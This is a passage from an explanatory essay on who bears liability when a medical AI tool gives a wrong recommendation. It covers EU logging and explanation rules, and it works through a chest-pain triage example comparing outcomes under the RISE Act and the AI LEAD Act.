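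A complete ban on these clauses would rule out some reasonable agreements. A large hospital group might be better than the developer at catching errors, and might sensibly accept more of the risk in return for a lower price. A small clinic that has to accept the developer's standard terms can't negotiate that kind of deal. Legislators could ban the clauses only in standard contracts, or only for customers below a certain size, and leave large organisations free to negotiate.

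### Records that nobody kept

A court can't divide responsibility sensibly if nobody knows what the tool did. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the version of the model, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that turned its output into a recommendation. Several suppliers may each hold part of this information.

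Suppose a tool rates a doctor's patient as low risk in April, and the patient's family asks for an explanation in November. The hospital still has the patient's data and the rating, but the developer replaced the model in June. When the hospital enters the same data again, the tool rates the patient as high risk. The April model may have been defective, or the hospital may have set the threshold badly in April and later corrected it. Without records of the April model and threshold, an investigator can't tell whether the developer or the hospital made the mistake.

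The EU's rules only partly preserve the evidence a victim may need. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. Providers must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years. But under the Product Liability Directive, a victim usually has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who was responsible. If an AI tool misses a patient's cancer, she may not find out for two years. By then, the log of what the tool did with her scan may be gone, even if the developer still has the documents that describe how it built the tool.

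The AI Act will also entitle people to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, such as a refusal of credit. They must ask the deployer, which may be unable to reconstruct the decision without the developer's help. A careful deployer would therefore make access to the records it needs a term of the purchase contract.

The directive's presumptions give developers a reason to keep good records, because a developer without records will struggle to rebut them. It creates no similar presumption against a hospital that kept no record of whether its doctor looked at the scan. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped patients in some fault-based claims, but not in the typical case where a doctor acted on advice. Patients have to rely on national rules about medical records, which vary.

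Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, that one AI agent may delegate a task to thousands of others, so that no human can easily work out what happened. He and two colleagues suggest borrowing from medieval English law on animals. They would classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether an owner can be made to answer for them. A tool that decides which emergency patients doctors see first would be like a dangerous dog with an owner, so it would need close regulation. This approach could ensure that somebody is liable. But in their example both the hospital and the manufacturer can be liable, and the approach doesn't settle how to divide a loss between them.

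### One wrong recommendation under two bills

Suppose a hospital buys software that estimates whether patients with chest pain can safely go home. The tool often underestimates the risk for people under 40. The developer discloses this in its documentation, but the screen shows only "low risk". A doctor with eight minutes per patient accepts this answer for a 35-year-old woman and doesn't open her heart trace, which shows a problem. She has a heart attack at home and suffers $1 million of harm.

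Under the RISE Act, the developer would probably owe nothing. It disclosed the weakness, and leaving the warning off the screen is unlikely to count as recklessness by itself. The patient could still sue the doctor and the hospital for malpractice under state law. The doctor would struggle to defend not looking at the heart trace, although the eight-minute limit might make a jury more sympathetic to her and less sympathetic to the hospital.

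The result could change if the developer had discovered the weakness on 1 March and told nobody. It would have had until 31 March to update its documentation, so it could still be immune if the heart attack happened on 20 March. If the heart attack happened on 10 April, the patient could argue that the developer had lost its immunity, but she would have to show that the missing update caused her injury. The developer could reply that a doctor who didn't open the heart trace wouldn't have read the update either. The more a user over-relies on the tool, the more easily the developer can argue that better disclosure would have made no difference.

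Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient would have a much better claim against the developer. She could argue that a reasonable alternative design would have displayed the warning for every patient under 40, or shown the heart trace beside the recommendation. It was foreseeable that a hurried doctor would trust a plain "low risk". The developer would probably point to its documentation and blame the doctor. The patient would also need evidence that the alternative design would have changed what the doctor did, which an experiment that gave doctors both versions could provide.

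The hospital neither modified nor misused the tool. If the developer was solvent and part of the case, the court would have to dismiss the hospital from the federal claim. The patient could probably still bring her malpractice claim under state law, but courts would have to decide how the two claims fit together.

| Situation | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer disclosed the weakness but left it off the screen | Doctor or hospital, through a malpractice claim | Developer, if a safer design was reasonable and would have prevented the harm; probably also doctor or hospital under state law |
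| Developer missed the deadline for disclosure and this caused the harm | Developer can be sued under existing law, as can doctor and hospital | Developer, for failing to warn |
| Developer is liable but bankrupt | Doctor or hospital, but only if they were careless | Hospital, in the developer's place |
| Tool was reasonably safe and the doctor was careful | Patient bears the loss | Patient bears the loss |

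If the developer were bankrupt, the AI LEAD Act would let the hospital seek reimbursement from it, but the hospital would have to join the other creditors and might recover very little.
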